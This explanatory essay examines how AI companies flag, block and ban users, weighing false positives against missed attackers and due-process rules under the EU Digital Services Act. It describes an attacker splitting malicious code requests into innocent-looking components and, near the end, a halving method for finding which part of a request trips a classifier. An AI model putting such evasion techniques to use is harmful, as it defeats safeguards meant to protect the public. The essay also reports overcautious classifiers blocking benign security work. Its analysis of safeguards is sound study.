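# Wrongful bans and missed attackers: the error costs of sorting AI users into good and bad

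## How AI companies judge accounts, and the two ways of getting it wrong

Companies that offer AI models to the public set rules for their use and take access away from people who break them. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Misuse here means using a model to cause harm or to break the provider's usage rules. Examples include having a model write a phishing email and reselling access without permission. Nobody can read everything that hundreds of millions of users type, so the companies use automated systems to pick out a small share of the traffic, and staff review part of that share.

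This sorting goes wrong in two ways. A false positive is an honest user or harmless request that the company treats as misuse. A false negative, or miss, is real misuse that the company does not flag or act on. A programmer banned by mistake loses a tool that their paid work may depend on, and a missed attacker keeps using the same tool against other people. With a given detector, a company can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

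### From a flagged request to an appeal

Checks for misuse start while the model is answering. A classifier is an automated system that scores a request, a conversation or an account for likely misuse, and a flag is its signal of possible misuse. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each built to detect a particular kind of harm. These classifiers are versions of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or trained for the task.

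A flag, which is not yet a sanction, may lead the system to add instructions that steer the model's answer or to stop the answer altogether. On recent Claude models, the system may also send the request to a less capable model, a step known as a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set off a flag.

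A single request seldom shows whether a user is dangerous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead asked for components, such as code that reads the passwords stored in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI places many such requests in a "gray zone" because translating a text or modifying code may be innocent or abusive, depending on the context, so it looks for patterns of behaviour. Anthropic does this by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for concerns about the account. This can reveal an automated propaganda campaign even when each message looks harmless.

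Waiting for signals to build up also protects honest users, because small error rates add up over many requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests in a month then has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors fall at random. But errors often fall repeatedly on the same users. Testing software for weaknesses is dual-use work, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and a professional tester may send requests that trigger the classifier every working day. A rule that only counts flags will pick out that tester along with the attackers. When an account sends many apparently risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI temporarily runs extra checks on it, which can extend to every request, whatever its subject. Activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can trigger the checks in ChatGPT.

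After automated systems flag an account or conversation, a person may review it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, says trained staff assess what was flagged in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a more detailed review or poses little risk. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API (which developers use to build Gemini into their own software), reviewers can confirm or correct the automated classification. Reviewers can do the same under Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* rules for the OpenAI models it hosts, but Microsoft skips human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring. It is less clear how often a person reviews an account before it is banned. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*, which covers all kinds of content, says only that staff "may review" what the systems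 flag.

It is also unclear how sure a company has to be. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or cut off a user if it "suspects" a violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, a page of enforcement data, requires the company to "learn" of a violation, which sounds more like a finding. Neither document specifies a probability. In practice, the policy leaves the company free to act on suspicion.

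Sanctions range from a warning to a permanent ban. Google's sanctions for developers start with an email asking about their use, followed by temporary limits, suspension and, "as a last resort", closing the account. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately for what it considers a bannable offence, and it has a zero-tolerance policy on helping people commit violence.

The user may then appeal. Anthropic asks people to log in to the banned account and fill out a form. It also lets them export their data, though it may restrict this depending on the violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals. OpenAI reverses the sanction if an appeal succeeds, but warns that misusing the complaints process may also lead to action.

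### Requests, accounts, people and organisations

How much harm a mistake does depends on what the company was judging. If a classifier wrongly flags one request to Claude Opus 5 about computer security, a weaker model answers, a notice explains the switch, and the user can edit the message and try again. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The mistake can affect the whole conversation, because the weaker model stays selected until the user changes it back, and the old message may then set off the classifier again. Still, the user keeps the account and can do everything else with it.

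A mistaken ban takes away all of that at once, including work that no classifier flagged. An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. A thief can take one over, colleagues can share one, and a single person can run many, as the malware developer did. Companies therefore try to keep out the person behind the account. OpenAI may ban the same user's other accounts and take steps to stop new ones, and Anthropic forbids banned users to come back through a different account. These measures make all bans harder to evade, including mistaken ones, since an honest user who opens a second account has now broken a rule.

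One user's conduct can cut off an organisation's other users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers suspicious traffic from a business that builds on its models. If the business has given each of its customers an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the entire organisation. Either suspension is temporary, and a customer who needs access before the seven-day period ends must contact support. Anthropic also puts organisations on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing.

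*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer whose Google account was disabled in November 2026 during an identity check required to use Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google restored the account within a day. It said that systems that look for hijacked accounts had suspended it by mistake, and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI usage. Other developers were still alarmed. They pointed out that a ban from Claude or Codex takes away a coding tool, whereas a ban from Google can also take away email, photos and the means of resetting passwords elsewhere.

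Google replied that its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service. Its written rules allow broader penalties. Gemini users who repeatedly violate them may face restrictions on their Google account, and the last enforcement step for developers can include losing "other Google services".

### Grounds for a ban

An AI company can ban a user without thinking them dangerous. Anthropic lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and violations of its terms of service. The usage policy alone forbids a wide range of conduct, from developing biological weapons and building malware to having erotic chats and submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution.

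A separate part of the policy protects Anthropic's own platform. Under it a user can lose access for:

- automating the creation of accounts, or using several accounts to avoid detection
- returning after a ban
- giving people in unsupported regions access
- paying with a stolen card or evading payment
- reselling access
- using Claude's answers to train another AI model without permission, known as distillation
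- trying to talk the model out of its safeguards, known as jailbreaking.

AI companies can also judge an account by who owns the organisation behind it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisation operates. The restriction covers every employee of such a firm, whatever they want to use the model for.

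OpenAI's reasons for deactivating accounts are similarly mixed. They include harmful uses, sharing an account or API keys inappropriately, ignoring warnings, and failing to complete an identity or age check. OpenAI gives users in Italy 60 days to prove their age, then disables the account until they do. The company may also suspend an account it believes someone has broken into, in which case the user is the victim.

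So a ban can be correct under the rule even when the user is harmless. Banning someone who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with homework is correct under a regional rule, but it would be a false positive if the goal were to identify dangerous people. Anyone reporting a figure for bans or mistaken bans needs to state which rule was applied.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags when its target is rare. If a service has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is misusing it (the base rate), there are 10,000 misusers and 99,990,000 honest accounts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest accounts.

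The detector then flags 9,000 misusers and misses 1,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts, or 99,990, which brings the total to about 109,000. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, is 9,000 divided by 108,990, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flagged accounts belong to honest users, although the detector is right about 99.9% of all accounts.

In general, with base rate *b*, a share *d* of misusers caught and a share *f* of honest accounts wrongly flagged:

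precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Case | Misusers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Misusers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 9,000 | 99,990 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Detector catches every misuser | 10,000 | 99,990 | 0 | 9% |
| Ten times fewer false flags | 9,000 | 9,999 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Misuse ten times as common | 90,000 | 99,900 | 10,000 | 47% |

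Catching every misuser barely improves precision. Cutting false flags tenfold improves it a great deal, but more than half the flags are still wrong. The last row is relevant to the grounds for bans because fake accounts may be far more common than people planning an attack. With the same error rates, a detector would be much more trustworthy when looking for the more common problem.

The argument comes from computer security, where Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to software that detects break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them traces of real intrusions. If the software flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged about one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.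 Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

Axelsson also worried that people would stop trusting an alarm that was often wrong. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people do so well before half of its warnings are false. No such experiments had been done in intrusion detection at the time, so Axelsson was extrapolating, and applying the finding to AI companies' reviewers extrapolates further. But a reviewer who has just cleared eleven honest users could easily clear the twelfth user too, even if that user is an attacker.

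Review can still spare many honest users from sanctions. If staff in the starting example upheld nine in ten of the true flags and one in twenty of the false ones, 8,100 misusers and about 5,000 honest users would face a sanction. Precision would rise to 62%, but staff would have to read about 109,000 cases and would clear 900 misusers the classifier had caught. This assumes that reviewers can find information the classifier lacked. When the request itself is ambiguous, there may be little more for them to find.

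The company also chooses its threshold, the score or probability of misuse above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more honest people, so the right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false flag. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a cautious choice. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology requests blocked because it feared that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the blocked requests were very likely harmless, but Anthropic blocked them on purpose, as what it calls a safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A better classifier can reduce false positives without a matching rise in misses, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. These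 safeguards blocked individual requests, and the affected users kept their accounts.

People disagree about what a company should do with a flag that is probably wrong but might be right. One view is that it should block and ban on suspicion, since a single missed attacker may do more harm than many mistaken bans. Another is that nobody should lose an account without proof, reasons and a working appeal. A third is that companies should replace the yes-or-no decision with graded responses: warnings, limits, temporary suspensions, and wider access for people who have verified their identity. The dispute is partly about fairness, but much of it depends on facts, including how often bans are wrong, what an honest user loses, and how much damage a missed attacker does. It also depends on whether a ban stops attackers or sends them to a new account or another provider, whether milder sanctions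 change what people do, and whether identity checks can tell honest users from dangerous ones.

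## The case for blocking and banning on suspicion

People who want AI companies to act on suspicion argue first that missing an attacker can do much more harm than banning a legitimate user. A programmer who loses an account by mistake may lose a week's work or a client. Someone who uses the same tool to shut down a hospital's computers, or to make a virus more contagious, may hurt thousands of people who never had an account. The company can also reverse a ban or relax a rule later, but it can't undo an attack.

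Waiting for proof also favours users who are good at looking innocent. Anthropic gives two examples from biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A weapons programme could describe its work in similar terms. A company that acts only when a request has no possible innocent explanation will mostly catch careless people. A careful inquiry also gives a real attacker more time.

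None of this tells a company how much suspicion is enough. That depends on how bad each mistake is, and the calculation is short.

### How sure a company needs to be

Suppose a wrongful ban costs *F* and a missed misuser costs *M*, in any unit that suits both. The company thinks an account belongs to a misuser with probability *p*. If it bans the account, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it leaves the account alone, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Banning is the cheaper choice when

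*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The computer scientist Charles Elkan derived the general rule, which also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In the simple version, only the ratio of *M* to *F* matters, so the table sets *F* at 100.

| Cost of a miss (*M*) | Ban when the probability of misuse exceeds | Wrongful bans worth accepting to stop one misuser |
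|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

The detector in the earlier example flagged 9,000 misusers and 99,990 honest accounts, so a flagged account has about an 8% chance of belonging to a misuser. If the harm from a missed misuser is set at 1,000, banning every flagged account does about 10 million of harm to honest users and prevents 9 million, so the company should not ban them, though the margin is narrow. If the harm is set at 1,000,000, the same bans prevent 9 billion, and by this reckoning the company should ban every flagged account even though about eleven in twelve of those bans are wrong.

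Banks face the same problem with card payments. Elkan points out that refusing a large purchase can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% on an honest one. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20 because this may prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 4%, but a $50 purchase only if it is above 23%.

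The top rows of the table are a reason not to be strict in every case. Many accounts that AI companies ban belong to people who broke a rule without putting anyone in danger. Where missing a violator would do less harm than a wrongful ban, the company should be more than 50% sure before it bans someone. The formula supports banning on slight suspicion only where the possible harm is very large.

It also needs better inputs than companies usually have. For example, a classifier's score may not be a real probability, because developers may train the classifier on data in which misuse is far more common than in real traffic. Elkan proves a formula that corrects for this. Suppose half the training examples were misuse and the classifier gives an account a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 10,000 real accounts is misusing the service, the odds fall to 9 in 9,999, and the true probability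 is about 0.09%. That is a hundred times too low for a ban when *M* is 1,000, but high enough when *M* is 1,000,000.

Nobody knows *M* for a biological attack to within a factor of ten, and when *M* is very large, a tenfold change in it moves the threshold tenfold. *M* should include only the harm that a ban would prevent. If nine in ten banned attackers carry on elsewhere as before, an *M* of 1,000 shrinks to 100 and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%.

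The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Elkan's $20 is what an annoyed customer costs the bank, and the customer may lose more. An AI company that counts only its own losses could ban too readily because it undervalues a freelancer's livelihood, or too rarely because it undervalues the harm to victims of an attack, most of whom aren't its customers.

### When the threshold falls below the base rate

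In the running example, 1 account in 10,000 is misusing the service, so before the company looks at any evidence, each account has a 0.01% chance of belonging to a misuser. That is almost exactly the threshold when *M* is 1,000,000. If a miss costs more than that, the company should restrict every account it knows nothing else about.

A detector can clear some of those accounts, but not if *M* is high enough. The accounts it did not flag still include 1,000 misusers among nearly 100 million, so each has about a 0.001% chance of belonging to a misuser. When *M* is 100 million, the threshold for banning is a tenth of that, so the formula implies banning every account, whether or not the detector flagged it.

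A conclusion that applies to every user is not evidence against any particular user. It means the capability is too dangerous to offer openly, and a company can withhold a capability without banning anybody. Withholding it also does much less harm to users. Banning all 100 million accounts would do about 10 billion units of harm, on the scale used above, which is roughly what the 10,000 misusers would do at a million each. If the company removes only the dangerous capability, and the average user loses 1 unit instead of 100, the total loss is 100 million. Most users would lose nothing, since they never ask for the capability.

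A company's promise to loosen limits later is also more believable for restrictions on a capability than for bans. Relaxing a restriction benefits everyone at once, while a mistaken ban stays in place until somebody reviews that account.

### Claude Fable 5's launch rules

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. For everyone else, Anthropic said it used classifiers to look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate restriction on AI development was hidden from users.

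Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model for the time being. In its August account, it put the share of biology queries at "almost all".

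*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company relied on a much larger safety margin in cybersecurity than for any earlier launch. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

In July Anthropic published the categories behind these decisions:

- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as developing ransomware. The classifiers should always block it.
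- **High-risk dual use:** work such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that tends towards defence, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow much of it but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
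- **Benign:** secure coding, debugging, responding to a break-in and similar work. The classifiers are not supposed to block it, though they sometimes do.

Anthropic says a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depending on who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier that reads only the request can't reliably determine either. Blocking all penetration-testing requests is crude, but it doesn't require the company to guess who is a criminal.

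According to Anthropic's early figures, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false positive rate. The disruption could also fall mostly on a few groups. If biologists and security staff accounted for 4% of sessions, and all of them fell back to the weaker model, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

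### What security researchers said

Security researchers complained almost immediately. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including one to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted ordinary work on detecting and responding to break-ins.

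Anthropic deliberately blocks some of the work that offensive researchers do, but it lists secure coding and incident response as benign. By its own account, then, the reported blocks on that work were false positives, and they affected people who protect others from attack. These are individual reports and can't show how often this happened.

Anthropic conceded at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", but argued that strict rules let it release the model sooner. It later wrote that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In June it had told the news site Axios that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

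I find no easy answer to this in the complaints themselves.

On the day a model comes out, the company knows less than it ever will again about how people will misuse it. If a request falls back to another model, the user still gets an answer from a strong one. Delaying the release would have kept Fable 5 from everyone, including the large majority whose sessions never set off a classifier.

The defence is weaker if the safeguards don't stop the attackers who matter most. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with time, money and motivation. On that view, defenders bear the full burden of the rules, which prevent only part of *M*. Slowing an attacker still has some value, because it gives the company more time to notice. Strictness also lost Anthropic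 some goodwill. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user.

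In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. It said new releases would essentially stop if governments applied that standard to the whole industry. Honest users can make a similar argument against bans on suspicion, since almost anyone could lose access if a small possibility of misuse were enough.

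Anthropic also reported that weaker, publicly available models could produce the same results. If so, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used one of them instead. *M* should include only the extra harm that access to this model makes possible.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On 4 July, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей*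 (Antipov, 2026) reported that the model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

### How the limits came down

Anthropic loosened the rules, as it had promised. The biology change came on 7 August, 59 days after launch, and the main cybersecurity change on 1 September, after 84 days. Both changes left some restrictions in place. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology and toxicology stayed off limits, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research. The temporary limit had no end date for them, although Anthropic was preparing a separate programme for verified scientists.

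The headline figures were about 85% fewer fallbacks in biology and about 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity. A better classifier can produce drops like these, but so can a decision to allow things the company used to block, which may let more misuse through. Counting interventions doesn't reveal the cause, so someone has to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, including harmful ones, and compare both kinds of error.

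In biology, Anthropic changed its policy and improved its classifier. Its rewritten rules exempted harmless uses such as interpreting lab results, many of which it had knowingly blocked. The classifier also had to get better at distinguishing these uses from virology, so that it could allow them while still blocking virology. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

It also isn't entirely clear what fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to a narrower group, harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August announcement gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier, and says only that the new one would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content.

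Anthropic announced the cybersecurity figure with a new model, Claude Fable 5.1. It told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. It attributed this partly to a new rule that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. The new rule spares honest users by allowing searches that the company had chosen to block, which doesn't require a more accurate classifier.

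Separate evidence suggests that accuracy improved. For its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from earlier models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did. Anthropic had never meant to block this kind of work, so most of the reduction probably came from better sorting. The new classifiers still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5's did.

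The system card also defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". In June, Anthropic had used the term for harmless requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks on purpose. Under the September definition, a company could widen its margin, block more honest users and still report fewer false positives. The 60% figure for interventions avoids this problem because it counts every block.

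Anthropic published more about misses in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's test of harmful requests, and they resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's. Outside testers found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. These results don't suggest that the looser rules let more serious misuse through.

But they can't rule out a small increase. If a classifier catches all of 1,000 harmful test examples, its true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.3%, and it could be higher for attacks unlike those in the test. A difference of that size matters when a single miss might be catastrophic. Neither the August nor the September announcement includes an estimate of how much real misuse the stricter launch rules had stopped, so outsiders can't weigh that benefit against the access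 honest users lost.

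## The case for proof, reasons and appeal before a ban

People who want due process see a ban as a penalty, and they don't think the number of attackers elsewhere on a service is a reason to penalise a particular user. They object to justifying bans on suspicion by adding up losses across all users, because if one attacker could do enough harm, that calculation would support banning ten thousand users who did nothing wrong. They think a company should be able to point to a rule that the user could have read. Its evidence should be stronger the more the user stands to lose, and someone with the power to reverse the decision should review it.

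The formula partly supports this view. A permanent ban harms an honest user more than a one-day suspension does, so it requires a higher probability of misuse. But the due-process view conflicts with the formula when missing an attacker would be catastrophic, because the formula then justifies a ban on slight suspicion. Someone who holds the due-process view can accept Fable 5's blocks on virology, since blocking a request doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong, and still object to banning a virologist for making the request.

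They also argue, on practical grounds, that the user often has evidence the company lacks. A penetration tester has a contract with the client, but a reviewer who rereads the flagged request can't see it. In the earlier example, staff review left 8,100 misusers and about 5,000 honest users facing a sanction. Suppose 3,000 of the honest users appeal and 90% of them succeed, while 810 misusers appeal and 10% succeed. The company then reinstates 2,700 honest users and 81 misusers, and precision rises from 62% to 78%. This result assumes that honest users have better evidence than attackers, even though attackers can forge contracts.

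### What the norms require

The Santa Clara Principles set out this view for companies that moderate what people post online. Human rights groups and academics launched them in 2018, and 14 organisations wrote the current version after consultations in 2020 and 2021. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed them.

Under the principles, a company should publish clear rules on when it will suspend an account. It should use automated systems to suspend accounts only when it has "sufficiently high confidence" in the systems' accuracy, even if people review the results. It should send the user a notice that identifies the content, cites the specific clause and explains how the company detected the problem. The notice should stay available after the account closes. On appeal, someone who took no part in the original decision should consider any new information and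 explain the outcome.

The principles don't give a number for "sufficiently high confidence", so they leave open how much proof a ban needs. They are also voluntary and were not intended as a template for regulation. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) turns several of the same ideas into legal duties. Four articles in the Council of the European Union's text matter most here.

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
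|---|---|---|
| 17: reasons | Hosting services, which store information at users' request | A clear and specific statement of the restriction, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the rule and why it applies, and how to challenge the decision |
| 20: internal complaints | Online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information public | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and automation alone can't decide it |
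| 21: outside disputes | Online platforms | Access to a certified independent body, free or for a nominal fee. It normally decides within 90 days, but can't bind either side |
| 23: suspension | Online platforms | Suspension for a reasonable period, after a warning, of users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content |

None of these articles gives users a hearing before an ordinary ban. The statement of reasons can arrive on the day the ban starts, and users complain afterwards. Only Article 23 requires a warning first, and it covers a narrow group of repeat offenders. The law therefore supports reasons and appeal more than proof in advance, although Article 14 requires companies to enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way.

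Article 23 also lists what a platform must consider before suspending someone, including the number of violations, their share of everything the user provided, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. These factors would help with repeated false flags. Weighing violations as a share of use protects a heavy user with a few false flags among thousands of harmless requests. It doesn't protect the professional tester, but considering intention might.

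*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the Article 17 statement the most developed existing record with prescribed content for individual decisions. But the statement applies only when a company acts because information the user provided is illegal or breaks the company's terms. On a plain reading, that excludes bans for paying with a stolen card and probably bans for signing up from an unsupported country, and many AI bans are made on grounds like these.

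### Which AI services the Act covers

Someone banned from ChatGPT or Claude may not have all these rights. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported that the Commission called it a "hybrid service", which qualifies partly because it can search the web to answer users. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, an average of about 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT search each month in the six months to the end of September.

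The designation requires risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, starting in January 2027. It doesn't give users the rights in Articles 20, 21 and 23, which apply to online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

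Article 17 applies if ChatGPT is a hosting service, and legal scholars disagree about that. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that it is one, because users provide prompts and implicitly ask the service to store them so a conversation can continue. They cite Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the model produces the text, so users can hardly be said to provide it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers but not for the prompts.

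They also argue that custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish in a searchable catalogue, make ChatGPT an online platform. Shared links to conversations don't make it one, because no public directory lists them. Even if they are right, it isn't obvious that someone banned over a private chat could use the complaint rights that come with a public catalogue.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It covers ChatGPT, its search function, the GPT catalogue, a developer forum and the video tool Sora 1, but doesn't list the API or Codex, on which a programmer's paid work may depend. Anthropic likewise reports under the Act only for "certain features of Claude.ai". Microsoft's Copilot comes under the Act because Microsoft built it into the search engine Bing, according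 to *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), so its position also depends on the rules for search.

A user's rights therefore depend more on how the company built a feature than on how much a ban harms them. Someone who publishes a custom GPT as a hobby may have a clearer right to complain than a freelancer who loses API access.

Companies can offer more than the law requires. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that violations that could lead to account termination were typically found through manual review, and that a person reviewed appeals. Its general policy, *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. Where Article 17 applies, it would require this notice.

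### Whether wrongful bans weaken deterrence

Another argument for due process comes from the economics of law enforcement. When innocent people are punished too, people have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it protects them less from punishment. The economist Ivan Png made this argument about courts in 1986, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later developed it in their work on the value of accurate verdicts.

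Suppose losing an account costs a user *S*. Someone who breaks the rules has a chance *q* of a ban, someone who obeys has a chance *e* of a mistaken one, and breaking the rules brings a gain of *b*. Obeying has an expected cost of *e* × *S*. Breaking the rules has an expected cost of *q* × *S*, minus the gain. A user who thinks only about these costs will obey when

*b* < (*q* − *e*) × *S*

One more wrongful ban per 100 honest users therefore weakens deterrence exactly as much as one more miss per 100 rule-breakers.

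For most users, wrongful bans weaken deterrence only slightly. In the running example, a company that banned every flagged account would ban 90% of misusers and 0.1% of honest users. If an account is worth 1,000, the threat of a ban deters anyone who would gain less than 899 from breaking the rules. With no wrongful bans, that figure would be 900.

The calculation changes for people whose honest work resembles misuse. If a penetration tester who follows every rule still has a 40% chance of a ban, the figure falls to 500. The tester then has less reason to avoid forbidden shortcuts such as a jailbreak. They also have a reason to leave, because even honest use carries an expected loss of 400. Png recognised this second problem and proposed combining penalties with a subsidy for the lawful activity.

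The argument mostly fails for attackers who expect to be banned. If a fraudster can replace an account for 5, the threat of a ban gives them an incentive to behave worth at most 4.50, and cutting wrongful bans from 40% to nearly zero increases that incentive by only about 2. Neither amount matters to someone who hopes to steal thousands. A ban can still interrupt their work, but that effect doesn't depend on how the company treats honest users.

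So accuracy helps to deter people who value their accounts but are tempted to break a rule, such as by reselling access. There is little reason to expect it to reduce serious attacks. Explaining bans also matters, because *q* and *e* affect behaviour only through what users believe about them. If people lose accounts without explanation, other users may conclude that obeying the rules makes no difference, even when mistaken bans are rare.

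### What attackers learn from reasons and warnings

The main objection to explaining decisions is that attackers read the explanations too. Suppose a harmful request has 16 parts and a classifier flags only one of them. An attacker who can see whether a request was blocked can send half the parts, work out which half contains the flagged part, and divide that half again. This identifies the part in four rounds, while a notice that quoted it would reveal it after one.

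Warnings can also help attackers. Anthropic says it warns API customers when violating behaviour across the whole account reaches certain thresholds. An attacker who receives a warning learns roughly how much the company will tolerate, and has time to move to another account before a ban.

An attacker usually learns less from the reasons for a ban than from a visible block on a request. After a block, the attacker can easily try again and keep experimenting. Each ban takes away an account, though this is a weak defence if new accounts are easy to get. AI companies already show users many blocks on individual requests, which makes it harder to argue that naming the rule behind a ban would reveal too much.

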